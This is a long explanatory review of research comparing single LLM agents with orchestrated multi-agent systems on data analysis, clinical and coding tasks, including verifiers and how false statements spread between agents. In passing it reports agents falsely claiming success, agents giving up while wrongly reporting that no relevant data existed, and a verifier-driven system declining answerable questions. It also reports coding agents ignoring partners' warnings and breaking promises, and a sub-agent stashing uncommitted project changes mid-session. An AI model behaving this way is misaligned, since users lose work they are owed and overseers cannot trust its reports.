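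These contexts were far from full, with most responses using less than a quarter of the available window. In the open models whose reasoning Li and colleagues could measure, the models thought less about each question. In a batch of k questions, the reasoning per question shrank to roughly

k^−0.54

of its length for a question asked alone. (The exponent is the median across models and datasets.) For ten questions, that is 29%. Questions that needed long reasoning suffered most, while two sets of simple questions showed no loss. A crowded prompt can therefore reduce the thinking that each task gets, even if the model overlooks nothing.

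Giving each problem its own context does not always help. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) tested two reasoning models on 13 datasets and found that putting several problems in one prompt made the models reason less, while accuracy held steady or rose slightly. The mix of tasks may also matter. In *Evaluating LLMs with Multiple Problems at once* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B could often handle several problems from one source about as well as single problems, but they did worse than expected when the problems came from different sources.

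Similar material from other tasks is a plausible explanation for GPT-4.1-mini's collapse on the clinical batches, because a context full of discharge notes contains many dates and values that the model could mistake for the right ones. The batches mixed three kinds of task, but most of the tasks needed little reasoning, so shorter thinking is an unlikely explanation.

In Anchan and Sen's model, a single agent that clears its context between independent tasks gets the same benefit as a team, so the benefit doesn't depend on having a second agent. An orchestrator has more to contribute when nobody has listed the tasks in advance, but it then has to work out what the tasks are and can get them wrong.

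### A short note or the full history

Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment measures both losses on the same task. After 12 transactions, gpt-oss-20b processed the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh context with a note about the earlier work. With the full history, which averaged 6,200 tokens, it got 5.2% of the scored steps wrong. With a note of about 183 tokens, it got 2.0% wrong. The model had written the note from the history, so the note could not contain more information about the ledger, but the model used the note better. Compression still did some harm, since the model got 3.2% of steps wrong with a shorter note of 137 tokens.

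On ledgers of 100 transactions, the single agent and the chain of fresh agents each generated about 10,000 tokens per ledger. The chain got the final balance right in 10% of ledgers and the single agent in none. At 20 transactions, the chain was right in 64% of ledgers and the single agent in 49%, but the chain generated twice as many tokens, mostly because of the notes. So dividing the work can improve accuracy without generating more tokens when the history is long and later steps depend on it.

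Anchan and Sen also discuss a task by Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) in which a model must work out investors' transactions from long price tables. An expert-designed system with separate agents for each investor raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost 16% more. Automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points. The expert's design barely helped GPT-4o, whose score rose from 22.1 to 22.6, perhaps because it couldn't do the individual steps reliably even with a short context.

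This benefit can shrink when the parts of a task depend on each other. In Ren, He and colleagues' *OrchBench* (2026), which simulates plans with up to 1,000 linked subtasks, keeping the information that later subtasks needed mattered more than adding agents. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) concludes that splitting a long text helps when a model's confusion grows faster than the text's length and the parts depend little on each other. Klang and colleagues' clinical tasks were independent of each other, whereas each step of a four-hop question after the first needs the previous step's result.

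## Data analysis with and without an orchestrator

In the clinical batches, each task's requirements were clear, and one of three tools could meet them. In data analysis, the agent often gets a question and a collection of files or databases, and has to find out which of them matter before it can calculate anything. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,514 such questions to seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with and without an orchestrator. The orchestrator raised accuracy by 22.8 percentage points for models that tended to answer without looking at the data, but lowered it by 5.0 points for models that already investigated well.

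### The questions and the two designs

The questions come from four benchmarks, one of which has two kinds of task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 104 | Collections of files with irregular layouts |
| DataClaw | 492 | Company tables and policy texts, with names in two languages |
| FDABench, reports | 218 | A database, documents and the web |
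| FDABench, multiple choice | 320 | A database, documents and the web |
| HybridDeepResearch (HDR) | 380 | A database with no description of its tables, and the web |

*KRAMABENCH* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) bases its questions on published studies and reports. One question is how much money people lost to fraud in 2024 across all payment methods. To answer it, the agent has to find the right table among 136 files.

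The single agent can run Python code, query databases, open files and search the web. Its prompt tells it to compute values by running code on the data and to keep working until it has the answer.

In the divided design, the orchestrator has no tools. It splits the question among specialist sub-agents for files, Python, databases, and web and document search, and they return condensed results. A verifier accepts each result or sends the work back. Once it has accepted the results, another component writes the answer. Both designs use the same model and tools, and each is limited to 300 steps and 600 model calls per task.

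Sourati and colleagues also tested two other techniques: a written description of the data, and a short working memory that replaces the agent's growing history. They ran every combination, so each published effect of the orchestrator is an average over four comparisons. With neither technique, the orchestrator raised GPT-5.5 from 21.4% to 58.1% and lowered Astra from 69.6% to 61.0%. Both changes were close to the published averages.

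### Three groups of models

Sourati and colleagues measured twelve features of each single-agent run, none of which was accuracy. The features included whether the agent used a tool, how many sources it opened, how often it repeated an action and whether it gave up. The researchers averaged the features for each model and used a clustering algorithm to sort the seven models into three groups.

- Investigators (Opus 5.5, Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5) used tools in almost every run and based most of their answers on the results.
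- Premature answerers (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) often replied without using any tool, on 54% and 24% of tasks respectively.
- Early stoppers (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash) used tools but gave up in about 15% of runs, reporting that there was no relevant data. They had nearly always opened every kind of source the task needed, and at least one investigator solved 80% of these tasks.

Across all seven models, runs that used a tool to look at the data were right 43.5% of the time, compared with 6.7% for runs that answered without one. Looking at the data matters, but it doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two sets of runs covered different tasks.

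The grouping is tentative because it is based on only seven models. GPT-5.4 is a borderline case because two of the four clustering methods either placed it with the investigators or gave it a group of its own.

The table shows each model's average accuracy as a single agent and the change in points with an orchestrator. The average change is calculated from the results on the five task sets.

| Model | Single agent | KramaBench | DataClaw | FDABench reports | FDABench choice | HDR | Average change |
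|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 68.8% | +0.5 | +1.5 | −8.1 | −10.5 | −1.1 | −3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | −6.0 | −2.0 | −3.9 | −17.3 | −14.7 | −8.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 61.3% | −2.4 | +1.3 | −3.3 | −5.9 | −3.0 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.4% | +45.4 | +0.4 | +46.6 | +37.4 | +42.8 | +34.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | +15.3 | +6.7 | +19.9 | +6.4 | +7.4 | +11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6% | −6.2 | +2.7 | +5.4 | +4.8 | −3.4 | +0.7 |
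| GLM-4.7-Flash | 14.9% | +3.3 | +4.2 | +4.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Investigators lost 5.0 points on average, and their cost per task rose to 1.7 times its previous level. Premature answerers gained 22.8 points at 4.0 times the cost, and early stoppers gained 1.8 points at 2.3 times the cost. The change in cost also varied within groups. With an orchestrator and neither of the other techniques, Opus's average cost per task rose from $0.60 to $1.27, while Astra's fell from $8.46 to $4.76.

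Models with low accuracy tended to gain more from the orchestrator, which fits the 45% threshold from the six-benchmark comparison. But GPT-5.5 gained almost 35 points and Gemini gained less than one, even though they started from similar scores. Sourati and colleagues say this is because Gemini already looked at the data, while GPT-5.5 often did not. GPT-5.5's results on DataClaw support this explanation. It usually used tools there, and it scored 63% alone and gained almost nothing from the orchestrator.

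Across all 35 pairs of model and task set, however, the share of questions a model answered without a tool predicted the gain no better (correlation of +0.60) than its accuracy as a single agent did (correlation of −0.65).

### Forcing a single agent to look

GPT-5.5 made 4 to 16 times as many model calls with an orchestrator, so the extra calls alone might explain its gain. Sourati and colleagues tested this with two versions of the single agent. One version had to run an action before the program would accept an answer. The other also had to make as many model calls as the orchestrator system used on the same task. When the program rejected an answer, it sent the agent a neutral notice with the reason.

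| Benchmark | Single agent | Must act first | Must also match the calls | With orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 22% | 40% | 38% | 73% |
| HDR | 8% | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| FDABench, multiple choice | 3% | 6% | 6% | 40% |

These rules closed 31% to 37% of the gap on KramaBench and HDR, and 7% to 8% on the multiple-choice questions. The traces show that more calls did not help because the agent typically ran one action and then repeated an answer after every notice until it had used up the calls. In 50% to 86% of runs, this was the answer it had given before looking. On HDR, only 5% of the forced runs searched the web, compared with 98% of the runs with an orchestrator.

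The extra calls were therefore available but mostly wasted. An orchestrator asks for particular pieces of evidence, and the specialists have to return them. But the controls do not show that this requires several agents, because Sourati and colleagues did not test a single agent that had to list the evidence it needed and then find each item, or one whose answers a verifier checked against the data.

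A simpler remedy for GPT-5.4 was to turn on reasoning, which is off by default. At medium effort, this raised its single-agent accuracy from 37% to 72% on KramaBench and from 8% to 43% on HDR. Without reasoning, no set-up exceeded 63% on KramaBench or 23% on HDR, even with an orchestrator. Adding reasoning cost about the same as using an orchestrator. More reasoning did little for GPT-5.5, which at high effort still answered 78% of KramaBench questions and 87% of HDR questions without using a tool.

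The design of the single agent may also have contributed to GPT-5.5's habit. Lai and colleagues tested the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a single agent in a different program, and it scored 55.8% on KramaBench, compared with GPT-5.5's 22%. Claude's score fell to 12.8% when the researchers disguised the names and numbers in the data, so some of its answers probably came from memory. Even so, the gap is large enough to justify testing a better prompt for GPT-5.5 before adding an orchestrator.

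### How the strongest models lost accuracy

The orchestrator system usually reached every source the task needed, so missed sources do not explain the investigators' loss of accuracy. It used the same mix of tools as the single agent and made about two more calls per task. On average, the orchestrator turned right answers into wrong ones on 11.4% of tasks and wrong answers into right ones on 6.4%. The largest losses were wrong values from runs that had reached every source (4.1 points) and multiple-choice answers that left out or swapped options (3.4 points).

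According to Sourati and colleagues, the loss is confined to tasks that combine a database with documents and web search. The DataClaw results barely changed, which fits this. KramaBench, which has only files, fits less well, since the investigators lost an average of 2.6 points there. Most of that loss came from Astra, and 104 tasks are too few to measure such a small loss precisely. Astra also accounts for more than half of the investigators' overall loss.

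The verifier approved 87% of the investigators' wrong answers. If the specialists are wrong a third of the time and the verifier accepts their wrong results at the same rate, then out of every 100 results, 29 would be wrong and accepted, and the verifier would stop only about four wrong ones.

But the 87% may make this verifier look worse than it was. The system normally writes an answer only after the verifier has accepted the results, so a wrong final answer has usually passed the check. If the verifier caught a mistake and a specialist corrected it, the final answer was right and does not count towards the 87%. Sourati and colleagues also do not report what share of correct answers the verifier approved. If that was also 87%, the verifier was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

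The share of answers that flagged uncertainty also fell with an orchestrator, by 35 points for Opus and 29 for Sonnet. On questions that left something unclear, the investigators stated their assumptions in 23% of runs when working alone, but in only 8% with an orchestrator. One possible reason is that the specialists' condensed results leave out their doubts, and the verifier's approval then makes the results look settled.

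Astra's verifier, by contrast, kept rejecting usable evidence, and the orchestrator eventually declined to answer 15.5% of the HDR questions. If Astra would have solved these as often as the ones it answered, declining them lowered its score by about 11 points, most of its loss on that benchmark.

### A usable table rejected

One question was whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. As a single agent, Astra answered correctly in four calls. With an orchestrator, the verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other" as a source for fraud reports, and after 41 calls the system reported that the answer could not be determined.

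The table probably comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose consumer complaint data KramaBench uses. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) gives separate national totals for fraud (2.6 million reports), identity theft (1.1 million) and other complaints (2.8 million). For metropolitan areas, however, it combines fraud and other complaints in one table, "Fraud and Other Reports", and lists identity theft in another.

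The verifier's objection was therefore reasonable, unlike the orchestrator's rejection of a correct publication year in the web-search experiment. But a combined count can still answer the question in some cases. Suppose an area has 1,000 reports of "fraud and other" and 1,200 of identity theft. Fraud accounts for at most 1,000 reports, so identity theft must be higher and the answer is yes.

If the same area has only 400 reports of identity theft, the table is not enough to answer the question. Fraud made up 49% of the combined national total, which suggests about 490 fraud reports in this area, but the true number could be below 400. A careful analyst would give the most likely answer and explain that the table combines two kinds of report. The verifier could only accept the result or send it back, and further searching would not help if the FTC had not published the separate figures.

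*VerifierBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in verifiers that models write as programs. For each model, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every result for their task, right or wrong. In tests with Astra, about a third of the 222 verifiers rejected every result. When a verifier applies the wrong standard, sending the work back only uses more compute.

### More of the expected steps, fewer correct answers

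Some of the benchmarks also give a process score, which measures how many of the expected steps a run carried out. With an orchestrator, the investigators' average process score rose by 11.2 points while their accuracy fell by 5.0 points. A developer who looked only at the process score would conclude that the orchestrator had helped.

On KramaBench, a language model checks the agent's code for the steps that any correct solution needs, such as finding the temperature column. Code can include most of these steps and still produce the wrong number. When Lai and colleagues gave GPT-o3 only the question and the file names, its code covered 39.8% of the expected steps, but it answered 5.9% of the questions correctly.

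One of their questions is how often bacteria at a beach exceeded the safe level, with missing measurements replaced by a median. The data marks missing values with "M". A program might open the right file, select the beach, fill in missing values and calculate the rate, but get the wrong answer because it does not recognise "M" as a missing value.

Sourati and colleagues describe a similar mistake by Opus as a single agent. Opus was asked for a region's R&D intensity, which is research spending divided by revenue. It used an average stored in the data instead of calculating the figure from the totals, although it had obtained the right value in an alternative calculation. The two methods can give very different results. For example, if one company spends 10 of its 100 in revenue on research and another spends 10 of its 1,000, the average of their ratios is 5.5%, but the region's intensity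 is 20/1,100, or 1.8%.

Such choices are the main reason agents go wrong after they have looked at the data. Picking the wrong data or drawing the wrong conclusion from documents or the web caused 61% of the investigators' wrong values, while computation caused about a tenth. Across all groups, code that never ran caused 9.4% of wrong values without the orchestrator and 3.9% with it, but the orchestrator did not reduce the two main causes.

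The process score on FDABench is even less informative. With an orchestrator, the investigators' score for using the expected tools rose by 21 points, but the quality of their reports fell by 5.1 points. Without one, they had already searched the web in 87% of runs and queried the database in 93%.

Rerunning a single agent may help as much as changing the design. When a single agent had looked at the data and given a wrong value, the orchestrator and the other two techniques corrected 8% to 24% of cases, while rerunning the agent corrected 9% to 20%.

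### How much depends on this verifier

Sourati and colleagues tested only one orchestrator design. They do not print the verifier's prompt and report no runs without the verifier. Their experiments therefore do not show how much of the investigators' loss came from the verifier and how much from splitting the question or condensing the results. The cause of GPT-5.5's gain is also uncertain, since either the orchestrator's requests or the verifier's demands could have made it look at the data.

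A stricter prompt would not necessarily help. Under the same design, the verifier was too lenient with Opus and Sonnet and too strict with Astra, so a prompt that made it reject more of Opus's mistakes might also make Astra decline more questions.

Verifiers in other studies caught more errors. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided software and data tasks among a planner, an executor and a verifier, then compared the verifier's verdicts with automatic tests. Excluding 942 cases in which the verifier gave no verdict, verifiers accepted 49.4% of failing work and rejected less than 19% of passing work. Results varied widely by model, with GPT-5.4 Mini accepting 36% of failing work and Gemini 3 Flash 77%.

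Removing the verifier from the TeamBench system raised its average score by 5.5 points. That test used Gemini 3 Flash, the most lenient of the three models, so a better verifier might have been worth keeping. Some verifiers also tried to edit the executor's work instead of judging it, which could spoil a nearly correct solution.

TeamBench shows the same broad pattern as the data-analysis results, even with a different verifier. The team scored 15.7 points higher than a single agent on the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, and 6.8 to 10.1 points lower across the three-fifths where the single agent scored highest. As with the 45% rule, some of this contrast is probably due to chance, because a single agent's unlucky runs are easier to beat.

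A verifier can also reduce false claims of success without helping the agent solve more tasks. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a verifier that made a final check on simulated retail tasks rejected 61% of wrong outcomes and 17% of correct ones. It cut the share of runs that falsely claimed success from 57% to 21%. But the agent completed 40% of tasks with the verifier and 38% without it. Whether such a check is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

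How a system divides the work also affects its score. Lai and colleagues tested three systems on KramaBench, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their single agent scored 55.8%, a system in which an evaluator reviewed the agent's work scored 55.4%, and one in which a planner split the task for an executor scored 12.0%. In Sourati and colleagues' experiment, the orchestrator system changed Opus's score on the same benchmark by less than one point.

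In Sourati and colleagues' system, the specialists and the verifier ran on the same model. If that model tends to mistake a stored average for the figure a question asks for, a specialist may report the average and the verifier may accept it. Using a different model as the verifier might catch more mistakes, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this helps only if the verifier's errors differ from the worker's.

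## Coding and research products

Companies that sell agents can watch both designs on customers' tasks, which are often longer and messier than benchmark tasks. In June 2025, two of them gave seemingly opposite advice a day apart. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised against multi-agent systems, while Anthropic explained how it had built one for research. Both have a commercial interest in the subject. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) puts the company's valuation at $26 billion and its annualized revenue at $492 million. Neither company published a comparison with equal token budgets, so their accounts are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how much either design improves results.

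### A game whose parts do not fit

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines a request to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. An orchestrator assigns the moving background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original game. A final agent then has to combine them.

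Yan considers copying the user's request into every instruction insufficient for real products, because the user may have explained the task over several messages and the orchestrator may have learned something from its own tool calls before dividing the work. Yan's first principle is therefore that agents should share full traces, not just individual messages.

Even when both sub-agents have full traces of the earlier work, they may give the bird and the background different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results. This kind of error is hard to locate in any one message, because the parts can fail to fit even when both instructions are correct, both sub-agents follow them, and both reports are accurate. The mismatch arises because nobody chose one style for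 both parts.

Yan recommends a single agent with one continuous context, plus a model that compresses the history when a task becomes too long. Yan's game example is a thought experiment, and Yan gives no success rates. But Yan reports a real failure from 2024, when many coding products had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread instructions that were slightly ambiguous. By 2025, it was more common for a single model to decide on the edit and make it in one step.

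### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes an orchestrator whose sub-agents search in parallel and return condensed findings. With Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the system did 90.2% better than a single Opus 4 agent on an internal test. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic does not give the actual scores. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The sub-agents found the answer, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed.

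The system also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many, nearly four times the single agent's total. Anthropic says such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from extra searching, which a single agent allowed more tokens might partly match.

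Early versions sometimes created 50 sub-agents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. The orchestrator also wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The instruction left out which period to cover and how to divide the work, but it contained no false detail, unlike GPT-5's request for a song.

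Anthropic changed the orchestrator's prompt so that each instruction to a sub-agent gives an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. It also added rules for how much effort to spend on a task. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison may need two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten sub-agents. Anthropic gives no before-and-after scores for these changes.

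The same article calls most coding a poor fit for the design, because coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly run in parallel and agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. The two companies therefore disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Yan likewise noted that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, usually used sub-agents at the time only to answer questions, not to write code.

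### Why reading divides more easily than writing

Two sub-agents can read the same file without affecting each other. If their reports conflict, the orchestrator can compare them before it acts. But when two sub-agents write code, each may change something the other depends on.

A case from *CooperBench*, a test of paired coding agents, shows how this happens. A program had a function called edit_file, which changed one file. One agent renamed it edit_files and made it accept a list of files. The other agent worked on a separate copy of the code and continued with the old version, which it could still see. In simplified form, it wrote:

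```
command = f'sed -i "s/old/new/" "{filename}"'
```

This line builds a command for sed, a standard text-editing program. It works if filename is a single name such as "notes.txt". After the two changes were combined, filename held a list, so sed looked for one file whose name was the whole list and reported that no such file existed. Each agent's code made sense under its own assumption about the input.

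Version control software such as Git would not necessarily detect this mismatch. Git reports a merge conflict when two changes affect the same part of a file, but it does not check whether a function and the code that calls it agree about the input. A test that runs both changes together could catch an error that separate tests of each change might miss.

Merge conflicts are common even without such hidden errors. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found a conflict rate of 19.8% between parallel changes by instances of the same agent. About 42% of the conflict signals concerned whether a file existed, for example when one agent edited a file that another had deleted.

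### Paired agents without an orchestrator

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and the software company SAP tested how well agents coordinate such changes. They built 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task has two compatible features that may affect the same code. Either a single agent implements both features, or two agents implement one each in separate workspaces and can message each other at any time. In the two-agent set-up, the benchmark then merges their code and runs the tests for both features.

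*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, ParallACT, with a newer model. The 155 ParallACT tasks either require two changes to share an interface or make competing demands on the same code. The table shows how often both requests succeeded. The CooperBench percentages are calculated from the published counts. In ParallACT, the two agents in each pair did not know about each other.

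| Test | Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperBench | GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| CooperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| CooperBench | MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| ParallACT, shared interface | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |
| ParallACT, competing demands | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |

Khatua and colleagues report the loss in success inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that success is 30% lower on average, but in the text they put the loss at around 50% for the leading models. The loss calculated from the counts is 42% for GPT-5 and 45% for Claude.

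Messages helped the agents avoid merge conflicts but did not make them more successful. Pairs that shared a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the rest. But the agents mostly discussed where to edit, not what the code should do. In one task, two agents exchanged ten messages and over 3,000 words about adding two options to a function that groups items. One agent turned case-sensitive grouping off by default, as the task required, while the other reported that it was on, and neither noticed the difference.

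Agents also ignored information they had received. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an agent that warned its partner not to add the same section of code. The partner said it would add the complete section anyway, including the first agent's part. The merged program kept the partner's incorrect version of that part and failed its tests. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed traces and attributed 42% of the failures to agents that disregarded what their partner had clearly said it was doing, and 32% to broken promises.

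These results support Yan's second principle, but all the agents in these pairs were peers. An orchestrator could have chosen the default value and put it in both instructions. The tasks also overlap by design, so the results are weak evidence about work that divides into independent parts. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The number of pairs of changes that must fit together rises from one with two agents to six with four.

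In ParallACT, about half of the tasks succeeded when the second agent started from the first agent's finished code, compared with about a third for parallel pairs across both kinds of task. Taking turns lets the second agent see the first one's decisions in the code, but it takes longer than working in parallel.

### One writer with several advisers

Ten months after advising against multiple agents, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that Cognition had found some arrangements that worked. In most of them, several agents contribute analysis but only one writes the code, which keeps the implicit decisions about the code in one context.

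The coding agent Devin submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone can review before merging. A separate review agent finds an average of two bugs in each one, and about 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors or security holes.

Cognition found that this worked best when the reviewer started without any of the writer's context. The reviewer sees the changes and looks up whatever else it needs. Its context is short, and it may question a decision that the writer accepted, such as an insecure method the user asked for. This is an exception to Yan's earlier advice to share full traces. The finding also supports the guess that a fresh context helps a model catch errors, though Yan gives no comparison with a reviewer that had the writer's context and no rate of false alarms.

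Because the reviewer is missing context, it may object to something the user wanted or ask for work outside the task. The writer therefore uses the user's instructions to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Otherwise, the two agents can keep sending work back and forth.

In a second arrangement, a cheaper model writes the code and can consult a stronger one, which Yan calls a "smart friend". Cognition tried this with its SWE-1.5 as the writer and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the adviser. SWE-1.5 was not good enough at choosing when to consult the adviser or what question to send. Sending the adviser the writer's full context helped, as did broad questions such as "what should I do?" If the writer had not read an important file, the adviser's best response was to direct it to read the file and then send the question again. The arrangement worked better when both models were strong,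 because each could handle the subtasks it did best.

Cognition also lets Devin orchestrate other copies of Devin. Yan describes three problems. The orchestrator tended to give overly detailed instructions even when it lacked detailed context about the code, so it could impose a bad solution on a sub-agent that was better placed to choose. It also acted as if sub-agents had its information when they did not. Finally, sub-agents did not pass on discoveries that other sub-agents needed. Cognition worked on each problem separately and was still making improvements on all three.

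Devin does not strictly follow the single-writer rule. According to Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), each sub-agent works in its own virtual machine and can change code, while the orchestrator resolves conflicts. But the tasks Cognition suggests are easy to separate, such as testing each page of an application or replacing an icon library in independent batches. Once the orchestrator has chosen the new icons, sub-agents working on different files have few decisions to coordinate.

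### Where Anthropic would split the work

In its 2026 guidance, Anthropic also emphasizes how developers divide the work more than how many agents they use. It advises against giving one agent the code, another the tests and a third the review, since all three tasks require much of the same information. An agent that writes a feature should normally write its tests too. In one experiment with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer, the sub-agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the actual work.

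Anthropic recommends dividing work where the contexts are separate. Research on Asian and European markets can proceed in parallel, as can two parts of a program once their interface is settled. In the edit_file example, the orchestrator would first have to decide whether the function takes one name or a list. Parts that need constant discussion should stay with one agent.

Anthropic counts a reviewer's lack of context as a disadvantage, which seems to conflict with Cognition's experience. The difference may be that Cognition returns the reviewer's findings to an agent that has the missing context, so the reviewer can do without it. Anthropic still recommends separate verifiers for running tests.

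Anthropic has also seen teams spend months building systems with several agents and then find that a better prompt for a single agent worked equally well. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, advises developers to keep a single agent until they can identify an exploration phase that clearly benefits from parallel contexts. It cites Anthropic's 2025 article as evidence, so the two sources are not fully independent.

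### Larger teams of coding agents

Cursor, which sells a coding tool, has gone further than either company in letting many agents write at once. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) reports that Cursor first gave all agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents worked only as fast as two or three, mostly because they waited for each other, and a later version of this design made them avoid difficult tasks. Separating planners from executors solved most of these problems, and hundreds of agents then wrote a web browser with over a million lines of code.

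*Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compared an old and a new version of this system. Each had to rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual. With Grok 4.5 in both roles, the old version produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts in under two hours. Planners had unknowingly duplicated each other's work, and the code contained three packages for SQL, the database's query language. The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

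Several changes address conflicting decisions. Planners now make design decisions themselves and must not let two branches of the project decide the same question. They record their choices in shared documents, and a neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, although Cursor had earlier removed a similar role because it slowed the work. After four hours, the new version passed 73% to 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, and every configuration eventually passed all of it.

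The comparison shows that a better-organised team can greatly reduce conflicts, but it doesn't show which change helped most. Lin also reports no single-agent baseline. Yan objects that such demonstrations have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks.

A smaller team can have similar problems. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a session in which Claude Code ran four sub-agents on one codebase. Two had to learn the same part of the code separately. Another temporarily set aside all the project's uncommitted changes while others were writing, though nothing broke. When the orchestrator checked on a sub-agent's progress, it loaded tens of thousands of tokens of raw trace into its own context, and later did so again. Sharing full traces, as Yan advised in 2025, can therefore defeat one of the main purposes of delegation, which is to keep the orchestrator's context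 small.

### A controlled test of coding sub-agents

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) provides the kind of comparison the companies did not publish. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, built whole programs, either alone or with permission to delegate to as many as 20 sub-agents at once. Unlike the pairs in CooperBench, the sub-agents had an orchestrator and worked on the same files. Hidden tests measured the results.

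On randomly chosen tasks, sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did at least as well. Several agents can therefore write one program without the large losses seen in the paired tests, but the average benefit is small. Kim and colleagues also found little average difference between the two designs on SWE-bench Verified bug fixes.

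Sub-agents helped more on some hard tasks. On a database tool called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests as a single agent and 77% with sub-agents. The single agent had stopped once its own checks passed. Agents on this benchmark can run a finished copy of the program they are rebuilding, and a one-sentence instruction to start by exploring that copy raised the single agent's score to 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and sub-agents added only two percentage points.

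Lyu and colleagues also let agents continue for up to 20 hours of agent time on three hard tasks. A series of single agents, each starting with an empty conversation, made faster early progress than one agent that kept resuming the same conversation, so part of the benefit of sub-agents is available without an orchestrator, as with the clinical batches. Systems with sub-agents also divided their code into more files and shorter functions. This seemed to help on a program that displays differences between files, where the single agent had put nearly everything in one file. Where the single agent had already divided its code, the advantage of sub-agents was small or reversed.

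## How an error spreads and how its source is found

A team of coding agents can exchange thousands of messages before a test fails, and the agent that wrote the failing line may only have relied on a false statement from another agent. To repair the system, a developer needs to know how the false statement spread between agents and at which step it began. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately.

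### Counting the agents that adopt an error

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a known false statement through six frameworks for building teams of agents. They count an agent as having adopted the statement if its output asserts it or depends on it, but not if the agent mentions it only to reject it. Their main measure, S(t), is the share of agents that have adopted the statement at message step t.

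S(t) counts agents, not failed tasks, and this distinction also matters for the error amplification factors of 17.2 and 4.4. S(t) gives little information about a single agent, because its value in any one run can only be 0 or 1.

The model behind S(t) resembles a model of infection. Suppose that source i persuades an agent with probability pᵢ, independently of the other sources. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

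1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ),

where ∏ means that the terms for all sources are multiplied together. Two sources that each persuade with probability 0.3 give 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and a third raises this to 0.66. Each pᵢ is itself a product of two probabilities: that the source has adopted the statement, and that a source which has adopted it persuades its reader (β). A source that is 50% likely to have adopted the statement, with β = 0.6, gives 0.3.

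Agents can also drop a false statement, with probability δ per step. If s is the probability that an agent holds the statement now and E is the exposure term above, the probability at the next step is

(1 − δ)s + (1 − s)E.

With s = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and E = 0.51, it rises from 20% to about 59%.

The formula measures how likely an agent is to accept a claim, not how well the evidence supports it. If an orchestrator tells two sub-agents that a title is a song, and both return the song's year, the second report adds no evidence that the user meant a song. Under the formula, however, the orchestrator becomes more likely to accept that claim because it has received it twice.

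### Chains and central agents

In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the false statement by the end. In LangChain, an average of 89% had. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

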